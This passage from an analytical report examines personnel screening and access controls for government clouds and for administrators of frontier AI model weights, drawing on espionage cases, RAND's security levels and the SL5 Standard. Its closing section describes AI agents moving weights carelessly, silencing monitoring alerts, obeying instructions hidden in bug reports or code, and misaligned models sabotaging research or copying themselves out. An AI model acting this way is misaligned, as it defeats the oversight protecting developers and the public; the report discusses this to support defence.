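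Amazon would probably spend most of that even without restricting operators, because government agencies that want to run AI need chips somewhere, and the chips would cost much the same in a commercial region. The extra cost comes from duplication, such as spare machines, separate networks and secure rooms. Amazon hasn't said how much of the $50 billion goes to these, or how the sum is divided between GovCloud and the classified regions. The figure is also "up to" $50 billion, so Amazon could spend less.

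### Costs that no provider publishes

AWS, Microsoft and Google don't publish how many people operate their government regions, what they pay them, or how many of them work nights. They don't say how much of the government premium goes to staffing, compliance and profit. They also don't report how many repairs take longer because the right expert isn't allowed in, or what those delays cost customers. Without these figures, nobody outside Microsoft can test Indy Crowley's claim about the cost of hiring citizens.

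As a rough estimate, suppose that the 525 people in the staffing example cost twice their surveyed pay, or about $155 million a year, because AWS and Microsoft probably pay their specialists more than the survey average and must also cover benefits and managers. That could well have been too much for Microsoft's young government business in 2016. But the ten-year total is about $1.5 billion, or 3% of what Amazon now says it may spend on government AI capacity. A provider that can afford to build that capacity can probably also afford to staff it, if it can find enough people.

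## What does screening by citizenship and background stop, and what does it miss?

Hiring only US citizens gives a provider staff whom a foreign government can't easily order around. Background checks and clearance investigations screen for citizens who are dishonest, deep in debt or already known to the police. Both measures have some value, but the best-known insider threats of recent years passed such checks, and some foreign workers got past the citizenship rule by using an American's name.

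### China's National Intelligence Law

An engineer in Virginia who gets a call from Chinese intelligence can hang up and report it to the FBI, but an engineer in Shanghai can't. This is the best reason for a provider to care who its operators are.

People who make this argument usually cite China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 28 June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "according to law", and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads these provisions broadly. Officials may also question anyone, examine their files and commandeer buildings and communications equipment, and the law gives no explicit right to refuse. It allows punishment for "obstructing" intelligence work but does not explain how that differs from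 failing to help.

Other scholars read the law more narrowly. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University wrote in a newspaper article that Article 7 is "often misunderstood", and The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* (2019) disputed that piece. Jeremy Daum of Yale argued in 2024 that it is far from clear the drafters meant Article 7 to make citizens gather information. He noted that Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and that the law elsewhere describes intelligence work mainly as finding and stopping foreign-backed threats to China.

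This disagreement matters less than it seems because, as Daum told ProPublica, hardly anyone in China could refuse a direct request anyway. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish analysis, Carlsson (2025) starts from the broad reading and reaches much the same conclusion. She takes the law to cover Chinese citizens living abroad, but says it made little practical difference to them because the duty to help already rested on the party-state's power rather than on any statute. If she is right, repealing the law would leave the engineer in Shanghai just as exposed.

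### Nationality, location and family

The two readings of Section 1692 showed that a person's nationality and location are separate risks. Family abroad is a third. Chinese officials can put pressure on an engineer in Texas by visiting her parents in Wuhan, even though they can't arrest her. Carlsson notes that relatives or property in China give the authorities a hold over people abroad, so citizenship matters less in practice. The Chinese state may also still claim people who have given up their Chinese citizenship. Gui Minhai is a Swedish citizen, but the Chinese authorities maintain that he has taken back his Chinese nationality.

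A rule about nationality therefore deals with location and family only by luck.

| Engineer | What Chinese officials could do | US-person rule | Citizenship rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Arrest or question her, threaten her family | Excludes | Excludes |
| Chinese citizen in Texas on a work visa | Threaten her family, arrest her on a visit home | Excludes | Excludes |
| Chinese citizen in Texas with a green card | The same | Admits | Excludes |
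| Naturalised American in Texas with parents in Wuhan | Threaten her family, perhaps arrest her on a visit | Admits | Admits |
| American-born engineer posted to Shanghai | Arrest him or stop him leaving | Admits | Admits |
| Indian citizen in Hyderabad with no ties to China | Very little | Excludes | Excludes |

AWS and Microsoft can exclude an American working from Shanghai by requiring operators to work in the United States. It is harder to detect that an operator has parents in Wuhan. Microsoft lists identity, convictions, education, past jobs and sanctions lists among its checks on new employees, and none of these would reveal the parents. The federal questionnaire for national security positions asks about relatives, property and contacts abroad. This is one of the main things a government investigation adds to a company's own screening.

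An investigator can also check an American's past more easily than a foreigner's, because court records, former employers and neighbours are mostly within reach. A criminal-record check in another country depends on that country's laws, as Microsoft acknowledges in its standard, and on whether the local police tell the truth.

### Arrest, and the number of targets

Supporters of nationality rules also point out that a foreign suspect is harder to prosecute. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an engineer there who sabotaged a government cloud would probably never face an American court, and an engineer who knows this has less to fear.

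But this argument is about location rather than citizenship. The FBI can arrest a Chinese citizen in Texas as easily as an American, and Americans can leave the country. Marta Velazquez, a US citizen and government lawyer, spied for Cuba and recruited Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba. Velazquez moved to Sweden after Montes pleaded guilty in 2002, and she was still safe from extradition there in 2017, according to Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (2017).

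A nationality rule also reduces the number of people worth recruiting. Suppose a foreign service has a one-in-a-thousand chance of recruiting any given operator, and the chances are independent. The chance that it recruits at least one of *n* operators is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 99% for 5,000 operators and 39% for 500. This large reduction in risk comes entirely from having fewer operators, so a provider would get the same benefit by limiting access to the 500 people who need it most, whatever their nationality.

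The coercion argument therefore supports denying administrator access to people whom a hostile state can coerce. A provider can check citizenship in minutes, but using it as a proxy for vulnerability to coercion will wrongly exclude many people and wrongly admit a few.

### Snowden, Teixeira and the Akhter twins

Edward Snowden was a US citizen with a Top Secret clearance when he became a contract systems administrator for the National Security Agency in Hawaii in 2012. His first counterintelligence polygraph was inconclusive, and he passed the second, according to Morning Consult's *Declassified Snowden Report Says Stolen Documents Endangered Americans* (2016). Soon after moving to Hawaii, he began downloading information from the agency's networks. The House Intelligence Committee found that he removed more than 1.5 million classified documents. Snowden called the committee's report "rifled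 with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016), but nobody disputes that he took a great many files. He has been in Russia since June 2013, and no US court has tried him.

Snowden's 2011 background check, done by the private company USIS, was poor. An official review found that USIS had not verified his earlier work for the CIA, according to Government Executive's *Snowden’s Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013). ClearanceJobs' *Snowden’s Background Check Found Lacking* (2013) noted that the investigators interviewed only his mother and girlfriend, and failed to pursue a security violation at the CIA and an unreported trip to India.

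Accounts differ on how much the errors in Snowden's background check mattered. ClearanceJobs wrote that the investigation had missed red flags. But the Wall Street Journal, which obtained the review, reported that none of the individual errors suggested it had, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Feds Mishandled NSA Leaker's Background Check*. A careful investigation might have slowed Snowden's career, but it's much less clear that anything in his past would have shown an investigator that he was going to copy the NSA's files. The more direct failure was that an administrator could copy so much before anyone stopped him.

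Jack Teixeira, who also held a Top Secret clearance, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

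Teixeira got his clearance even though his school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and the local police had later refused him a firearms licence because of those remarks. Supervisors in his unit then caught him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but he kept his access. An Air Force investigation found that some of his colleagues had deliberately failed to report what they knew. The clearance decision was questionable, and the people who worked beside him had much better evidence than any database did.

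Opexus, a Washington software company, supplied more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. In 2023 and 2024 it hired Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers who had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to crimes that included a conspiracy to hack into the State Department. Opexus had run background checks, but they went back only seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. A web search on either name would have found the earlier crimes, which had been in the news.

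On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint through a government website that Opexus maintained. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and it was later used to break into that person's email, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. After learning about Sohaib's criminal record, Opexus fired both brothers on a video call on 18 February without first cutting off their access. Over the next few hours, they deleted about 96 databases of government information. One minute after deleting a Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs, The Record reported, citing prosecutors. A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm.

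At least three things failed at Opexus. The criminal-record search missed the twins' convictions by about a year, the company left their accounts open while firing them, and they could delete dozens of databases without anyone else's approval. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years. That would have caught the twins, but someone with the same 2015 convictions who applied in 2026 could still pass.

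Other companies probably face this risk too. The chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026) reminded Opexus in a letter that its FedRAMP certification required a screening policy. Microsoft's criminal-record search has the same seven-year limit. A Tier 3 federal investigation of government cloud operators would very likely have found a federal prison sentence for hacking a federal agency.

### Borrowed American names

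A citizenship check works only if the person whose passport is checked is the one who does the work. North Korea has exploited this weakness on a large scale by placing IT workers in remote jobs at American companies.

The worker typically lives in China or Russia and applies under the name of a real American, who may be a victim of identity theft or may have rented out the name. After the worker passes a video interview, the company posts a laptop to a US address, where an accomplice plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. A house full of these laptops is called a "laptop farm". The employer sees a login that seems to come from Arizona or New Jersey. Nisos (2026), a company that sells investigations of employment fraud, warns that some of these workers are among their employers' best performers, so a manager may see nothing wrong.

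Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her Arizona home for workers who had used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The background checks in such cases often accurately describe a real American with a clean record, but that person isn't the worker. Workers in Chapman's scheme also tried three times to get jobs at two federal agencies, mostly without success. This is modest evidence that federal hiring checks, which usually include fingerprints taken in person, are harder to get past than a company's remote ones.

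In another case, the scheme gave a worker overseas access to export-controlled data, which a US-person-only workforce is supposed to prevent. Federal prosecutors announced in June 2025 that the worker had got into the files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and that some of these files fell under ITAR. The same network had used the identities of more than 80 Americans.

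In early 2023, a Virginia company hired Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland for a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration. Vong was a US citizen who worked in a nail salon, and his application falsely claimed a degree and many years of programming experience. The company hired him after he showed his real passport and driving licence during a video interview. He then let a man in Shenyang, China, do the job under Vong's name through remote-access software. Vong had similar arrangements with at least 13 companies, which paid him more than $970,000. He received a 15-month sentence in December 2025.

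A stricter citizenship check would have changed nothing, because Vong was a citizen. A call to the university he claimed to have attended might have exposed him. Requiring operators to work in a supervised office or scan a fingerprint at each login might have too. Vong's employer didn't know that a foreign engineer existed, whereas Microsoft at least knew about the foreign engineers its digital escorts worked with.

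### What the espionage data show

The best public data on American spies come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after discovering that the Navy's John Walker had spied for 20 years. Its database covers 209 Americans who began spying between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted of espionage or a related crime. The rest include people who defected, died before trial or made a deal with prosecutors, but whose spying was supported by clear evidence. Researchers coded each case mainly from press reports, books and other open sources. Herbig compares three groups of cases, divided by when the spying began.

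| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Top Secret clearance | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| No clearance at the time | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Government contractor | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Aged 40 or over at the start | 24% | 24% | 51% |

The rise in spies without clearances doesn't necessarily show that clearances work. Of the 62 such spies across the whole period, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified information, and another 16 passed on information that wasn't classified. Gwendolyn Myers worked in a bookstore and a bank, and for three decades she helped her husband, a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance, spy for Cuba. A foreign service that can't get its own person into a restricted job can look for someone who already has one.

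Sixty per cent of the Americans who began spying after 1990 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and friends or relatives brought in the rest. Money was the most common motive (28%), followed by divided loyalties (22%). The coercion argument concerns people whom a foreign state pursues, so it does not cover most of these spies, who went looking for a buyer or a cause themselves.

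Some evidence also supports the worry about ties abroad. An earlier edition of the study found that 65% of American spies were native-born, according to Secrecy News' *The Changing Face*. The rest were presumably naturalised. Naturalised citizens were well under a tenth of American adults at the time, so they seem over-represented, though investigators may also have watched them more closely. A citizenship rule doesn't address this difference, because it treats native-born and naturalised citizens alike.

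### What a list of caught Americans cannot show

The PERSEREC database contains only Americans, so it can't show that citizenship rules are useless, even though nearly all of the famous spies were citizens. It would contain only Americans however many foreign spies the rules had kept out.

Even a database that included foreigners could not be used to compare the two groups' risk unless it also counted the honest people. Suppose a company has 900 citizens and 100 foreign persons in the same job, and three of the citizens and one of the foreigners are spies. Citizens make up 75% of the spies, but the rate is one in 300 among citizens and one in 100 among foreigners, so the foreigners are three times as risky. If the company replaced all 100 foreigners with citizens who spied at the same rate as the others, it could expect about 3.3 spies instead of 4, so most of the problem would remain.

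Nobody has published spying rates for US persons and foreign persons with comparable access. About 4.9 million people held a clearance when Snowden leaked his files, according to The Week's *Edward Snowden and America's security-clearance vetting problem*. Of the 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance, or about 1.4 a year. That is roughly one known case a year for every 3.4 million cleared people, assuming the number of clearances stayed about the same. The true rate is higher, since some spies are never caught. There is no equivalent figure for foreign persons because the government rarely lets them see classified information.

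Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, argues that the government should fight espionage in ways whose benefits outweigh their costs. That test is sensible, but nobody can currently apply it properly to citizenship rules. The case for those rules rests on reasoning about who can coerce whom, which is fairly strong for people inside China and weaker for an engineer who has lived in Texas for 20 years.

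### One-time checks and continuous vetting

A background check at hiring covers a person only up to that day. Half of the known American spies since 1990 were at least 40 when they began spying, so many had probably passed their first check years before. Similarly, an early NSA check on Snowden missed a change in his status at the CIA because the NSA did the check before he resigned.

The government traditionally reinvestigated people with clearances, typically every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. If a problem is equally likely to arise at any point in a five-year cycle, it goes unnoticed for two and a half years on average. Microsoft repeats its cloud background check every two years, which cuts the average delay to one year. Under continuous vetting, computers search criminal, financial, travel and other records all the time and alert an investigator when something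 new appears, perhaps within days of an arrest.

The Defense Department said in October 2021 that it had enrolled its entire cleared workforce in continuous vetting. Teixeira began leaking the next year, so he was presumably enrolled. He hadn't gone bankrupt or been arrested, so the system had no record to find. Snowden probably had no such record either. Continuous vetting is good at detecting debts, arrests and undeclared travel, which sometimes come before a betrayal, but it doesn't cover what people do at work. It also wouldn't have helped Opexus much, because the twins' convictions were already old when the company hired them.

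### What each layer adds

The citizenship check is the cheapest layer and, combined with a rule that operators work in the United States, provides most of the achievable protection against coercion. A company's background check removes applicants with a known criminal record, if it looks back far enough. A clearance investigation takes months, but it is the only one of these checks that seriously examines family abroad, debts and foreign contacts. Continuous vetting keeps some of that information up to date. Borrowed identities weaken all of these layers, so a provider also needs to confirm regularly that the person at the keyboard is the person it screened.

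Someone like Snowden could pass all of these checks. After his leak, the NSA began requiring a second person for some administrators' work, which controls the action instead of the person. If Opexus had required two people from different teams to delete a government database, it could have kept the 96 databases it lost, even after hiring twins it shouldn't have hired and mishandling their firing.

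## Which people administer model weights, and does the cloud division of labour fit them?

A frontier AI developer has to identify the people who administer its models' weights before it can screen them or make them work in pairs. A weight administrator is anyone whose access would let them copy, move, change or delete the weights, or give that access to someone else. Ordinary chatbot users can do none of this, because they only send the model text and get text back. Weight administrators inside the company are a more varied group than the operators of a government cloud region.

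### The jobs that reach the weights

Job titles differ between developers, and at a small company one person may do several of these jobs.

| Job | Access to the weights | Closest cloud job |
|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator | Can copy, move or delete the stored files | Storage operator |
| Cluster administrator | Controls the machines that hold the weights in memory | Server operator |
| Key holder | Can decrypt the files or let others do so | Key-management operator |
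| Inference engineer on call | Logs in to repair the service that runs the model | On-call operator |
| Data-centre technician | Can touch the disks and chips | The same job |
| Cloud provider's own staff | Maintain machines that the developer rents | The same job |
| Training researcher | Creates the weights and changes them | None |
| Interpretability researcher | Studies the weights and the model's internal activity | None |

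Training produces many copies of the weights, because the system regularly saves a complete set, called a checkpoint. Storage administrators manage these files, but anyone who steals an encrypted checkpoint still needs the key to read it. Cluster administrators may not need the key, because the chips compute with decrypted weights, which someone with full control of the machines may be able to read from memory.

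The storage, cluster, key-management, inference and hardware jobs resemble cloud operations. The people who do them keep machines running and seldom need to look at the numbers in a weight file, much as an Azure engineer seldom needs to read a customer's database. A developer could give these jobs to a restricted group without changing them much.

A developer that rents its machines also depends on the cloud provider's operators, whom it neither hired nor screened. In an ordinary commercial region, those operators may be of any nationality. Even if the developer restricts its own staff to US citizens, foreign operators could still reach the weights unless the hardware prevents it, as AWS says Nitro does.

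The two research jobs fit the cloud division of labour badly. GovCloud can use code written by foreign programmers because separate operators run it, and only those operators can log in. A training researcher writes the code, runs it on the live system and changes the weights with it, often in one afternoon.

### RAND's caps on access

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, proposed limits on how many people should have each kind of access. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. The report defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers a system can probably stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for an easy target, and SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 is meant to stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 most of the few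 operations to which those agencies give top priority.

RAND first addresses insider threats at SL3, where it would let at most 20 people copy the weights. Another 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own code on them through a connection that limits how much data comes out. Nobody would have permanent access. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy of the full weights, such as one for a new data centre. This is similar to the just-in-time access that Microsoft uses for Azure.

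RAND's experts disagreed about the numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's answer is to restrict what access allows, so that the number matters less. It describes three ways to do this:

- The security team approves a few functions that are hard to abuse. A user can send text and receive the model's answer, for instance, but cannot ask for the weights.
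- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but only a trickle of data can leave it.
- Researchers work freely on an isolated network in a guarded room, and nobody may bring storage devices in or out.

RAND also mentions GovCloud, for its separate network. At SL3, a developer that keeps weights in the cloud should use a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as "AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS". RAND's SL3 measures include background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights, but no citizenship rule. At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, which would ordinarily mean cleared citizens if it covers staffing too.

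An ordinary cloud contract becomes inadequate well before SL5. At SL3, no outside service should have access to the weights. At SL4, the developer's hardware needs at least a dedicated room, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the isolation requirements, though a more specialised service might.

### What developers have said

Public evidence about developers' own practice is thin, and much of it is more than a year old. In a May 2025 talk (*Security*), Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would fail even SL2. Thiergart co-leads a task force that works with these companies, so her estimate is an informed guess, but she stressed that nobody had published the companies'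 actual security levels.

Anthropic said the same month that it had begun requiring two people to authorise access to weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. RAND's scheme includes both measures. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, noted in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for comparable models. Those were public commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the task force's view that current best practice does not reach SL5.

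### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart's task force has since published the most detailed proposal for who may approach the weights, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the first draft, version 0.1, published in March, covers the measures that take years to prepare. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. They thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributing, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

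The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet, on which the developer trains models and does research. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network that hold the systems with direct access to the weights. Each enclave is in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature can run inside. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding there.

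That prohibition would change how researchers work. Suppose one wants to know which parts of a model respond to people's names. At present she might open a coding notebook, type a few lines, look at the numbers and adjust the next line. Under the draft, she would write the whole program outside the enclave and submit it for testing and signature. The program would then run inside, and she would receive only results small enough to pass the limit. If she had misspelled a variable, she would have to repeat the process. She could practise on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, which should catch most simple mistakes.

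The draft gives every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access it needs. A separate framework document defines the levels in detail.

| Level | Position | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | From basic company access upwards | Confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive access | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
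| SenL-4 | More sensitive still | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Weight custodian | The same interviews, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving |

In the March draft, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a company version of the federal questionnaire for national security positions. The company screens people again every 18 months at SenL-1, shortening to every 13 months at SenL-5. With a 13-month cycle, a new problem goes unnoticed for six and a half months on average, compared with a year for Microsoft's two-year check. A six-month cycle would cut this to three months, and RAND asked for one at SL3, a much lower security level. Continuous monitoring between screenings may make up some of the difference.

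Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights, so a custodian who wanted to leak the weights would need an accomplice. The company can enforce this dual authorisation with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

### Who needs an escort

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a protected area, or "Red Zone", without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Vendors and even SenL-4 employees need a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs everything they do. These escorts would be vetted far more thoroughly than the ones Microsoft's contractors hired, and would probably know the systems better. The Defense Department now requires escorts to understand the particular repair they are watching, but the draft does not.

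The escort rule may also cover far more than intended. A Red Zone is any area that may process or store protected information, and every point of access to the isolated network has to be in one, including desks in a San Francisco office. If the rule is read literally, a SenL-4 researcher would need a SenL-5 colleague to escort her all day. The company would have to either move most of its researchers up to SenL-5, which would defeat the purpose of a small top tier, or employ a huge number of escorts.

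The SL5 Task Force has since revised its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in a version dated 4 June. The screening rule now applies to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, who need vetting in proportion to that access. This narrower group makes more sense. But the problem remains, because the task force's *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 for anyone who enters a Red Zone unescorted.

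### Access without a nationality rule

The five levels don't depend on citizenship, so a Canadian and an American in the same job would have the same level. The federal security catalogue the draft builds on lists citizenship and nationality as possible criteria for screening outside developers, but Thiergart and colleagues assign those developers a sensitivity level instead.

Thiergart had given practical reasons for this in her 2025 talk. A very high proportion of developers' technical staff are not US citizens, and some are perhaps irreplaceable in critical positions. She said there was no time to move to an all-citizen workforce and that US clearances took too long for the industry. She proposed instead to accept anyone who wants to be on "Team USA" and can pass some new kind of check.

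Nobody has yet designed that check. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists equivalent screening standards for non-US citizens and foreign offices as unresolved. Microsoft acknowledges the same difficulty with foreign criminal records. It is worse for a custodian than for a junior operator, because an investigator may have to interview people in a country whose government wants the investigation to fail. The task force avoids using citizenship as a crude proxy, but it has no screening standard ready for the people whom that proxy would exclude.

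The SL5 Task Force doubts that a company can vet its own custodians well enough, whatever their nationality. The June revision of its *Personnel Screening* offers two paths. In the first, a formal partnership, the government investigates staff and decides who passes. The task force says this gives the strongest assurance but may require new legal powers. In the second, the developer applies the sensitivity levels itself, preferably with some information from the government.

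Government help with vetting AI staff has some support. Nevo wants federal agencies to design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one possible form of support.

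### A hypothetical team

Suppose a developer wants a specialist available at all hours in each of five roles: storage, clusters, keys, inference and hardware. This case is invented, and no developer has published its real numbers. Each role would take 5.25 people to cover, based on the earlier calculation for cloud services.

| Arrangement | Seats | People |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist in each role | 5 | 27 |
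| The same, plus one approver shared by all roles | 6 | 32 |
| Two specialists in each role | 10 | 53 |

A shared approver requires far fewer people than a second full team, but that one person has to judge commands in five fields. Microsoft's escorts ended up approving scripts they could not read for the same reason. Having two specialists in each role avoids this problem but requires 26 more people. Each extra data centre would add another hardware seat, or two under the two-person rule, because a technician has to be in the building to replace a disk.

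These numbers are close to RAND's caps. If only the storage and key specialists can copy the weights, that is 11 people, or 21 if they work in pairs, against a cap of 20. The whole team of 53 is slightly above the 50 people RAND would allow direct access. Even at $1 million per person, the team would cost $53 million a year, less than the $78 million GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A frontier developer can afford this, and it could probably find 53 suitable US citizens.

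The pairs are worth paying for. Suppose again that a foreign service has a one-in-a-thousand chance of recruiting any given administrator, and that the chances are independent. With 27 people who can each act alone, the chance that it recruits at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁷, or about 2.7%. With 53 people and a two-person rule, it needs at least two of them:

1 − 0.999⁵³ − 53 × 0.001 × 0.999⁵² ≈ 0.13%

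The risk falls by a factor of 20 even though the team has nearly doubled, and it falls further if both recruits have to be in the same role. But the calculation depends heavily on administrators acting independently, and the Akhter brothers show how that can fail. A rule that let the twins approve each other's commands would not have stopped them. A recruited administrator can also suggest which colleague to approach next. The federal catalogue recommends rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

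A team this small will sometimes run into a fault that nobody on it understands. Microsoft brought in an outside engineer through an escort. At SL5, by contrast, RAND would not let anyone connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault in production, so the developer has to accept a longer outage. That may be tolerable for research, but much less so for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

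### Researchers who need the weights

None of the 53 people above is a researcher, but researchers are why a developer cannot simply copy GovCloud's staffing rule. RAND noted in 2024 that many existing debugging and interpretability tools give their users full access to the weights, so these tools fit none of its three safer arrangements. An interpretability researcher with such a tool is a weight administrator, even if administration is not in her job description.

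Research code also changes every day, and it can leak weights without containing an obvious copying command. RAND gives the example of a function that reads one weight at a time. It looks harmless, but a program can call it repeatedly until it has all the weights. Training researchers normally choose a loss function, the formula that scores how wrong the model's output is. A researcher who can run the model with any loss function and see the scores can use them to extract the weights. A reviewer therefore has to consider everything a user could do with the code, including in combination with other approved code.

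A cloud provider has weeks to test an update in its commercial regions before installing it in a classified one, but a researcher who had to wait weeks for every experiment would get very little done. Dividing the code is more workable. A few trusted people maintain a small amount of software that reads the weights and rarely changes, and everyone else writes code that calls this software and never touches the weights directly. At SL4, RAND would delay any change to the weight-reading software by at least 24 hours so that several people have time to object.

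Under that division, most researchers no longer administer weights. They become something like GovCloud's customers, who can use the machines but not the provider's controls. This works well for standard tasks such as fine-tuning, where the researcher can send in examples and get back a score. It works less well for interpretability, because someone looking for an unexpected pattern inside a model can't say in advance which numbers she will need. Those researchers probably have to go into the isolated room, where the developer has to decide whether to trust each of them.

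Researchers who are kept away from the weights can still learn the company's other secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents and people's memories, so it cannot be isolated in one file. Someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Thiergart thinks the extreme version of this, as practised in secret government programmes, would reduce developers' productivity too much. In either case, a foreign intelligence service that can't recruit one of the 53 administrators may do nearly as well by recruiting a researcher who knows how to train the next model.

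### The value and size of one copy

A cloud operator who steals one customer's files takes nothing from the provider's other customers, but anyone who steals a single copy of a model's weights has the whole model. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet in 2023, and Meta could not get them back.

But weights are also much larger than missile drawings. A drawing may be a few megabytes, small enough to email. Frontier weights take up a terabyte or more, so a developer can protect them by limiting how much data anyone can take out.

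RAND suggests that a researcher might have a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to remove a terabyte. But a thief doesn't need the whole terabyte, because models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. With a tenth of the data to remove, one person would need 100 months, or just over eight years. Fifty people pooling their quotas, or one hacker controlling 50 accounts, would need two months.

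Individual quotas therefore protect well against one insider but poorly against a hacker who takes over many accounts. At SL4, RAND proposes a hardware-enforced cap on everyone's combined total, perhaps 5% of the weights' size a year. For the same model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so extracting the 100 useful gigabytes would take two years, however many people were involved.

A hard cap on output suits internal research better than a public service. If a popular chatbot writes ten billion words a day, at about six bytes a word, it produces 60 gigabytes of legitimate output daily. A cap high enough to allow that would also let out a terabyte in 17 days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the required output, and they designed it mainly for a developer that uses its best models internally. RAND's experts disagreed about output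 limits in general, with some considering them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

### AI agents as operators

AI systems now do some operations work. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and reading the results. It can search logs, change settings and restart a failed service, and with the right permissions it can also copy weights. None of the checks that cloud providers use on operators can assess an agent, because it can't have citizenship, relatives abroad or a criminal record.

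Suppose an on-call American engineer asks an AI agent to free disk space. The agent moves a folder of old checkpoints to cheaper storage, where many more employees can read it. No foreign person took part, and the log may show only the engineer's name. Much like one of Microsoft's escorts, he is formally responsible for commands he did not write and perhaps did not read.

An AI agent could also do harm by switching off a noisy alert while tidying up, since developers rely on monitoring to notice when someone is copying weights. Thiergart warned in her talk that AI systems may act with more autonomy than people working on insider security have faced before.

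Outsiders can also influence an agent through what it reads. A foreign engineer with no access to a developer's systems could hide instructions in a bug report or a piece of open-source code, and an agent with access might follow them, which would undermine a rule that only US citizens may administer weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose screening all outside data for such attacks before it enters the network, but they admit that the best available detection is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

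Two copies of the same model are a poor substitute for the two people in a two-person rule, because an instruction that misleads one copy may well mislead the other. A human who approves an agent's commands is a better check, but only if he understands them and has time to read them. If the agent issues several hundred commands an hour, he will probably start approving them without reading them.

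The draft standard partly addresses this by keeping agents that run research experiments outside the weight enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges. No code they write can enter an enclave without being tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues also describe misaligned models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a distinct kind of insider threat, but the draft leaves measures aimed specifically at them for later versions. For now, the safest course for a developer is to give agents no permission to copy weights or change monitoring, even when allowing it would be convenient, such as overnight.

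### What confidential computing can replace

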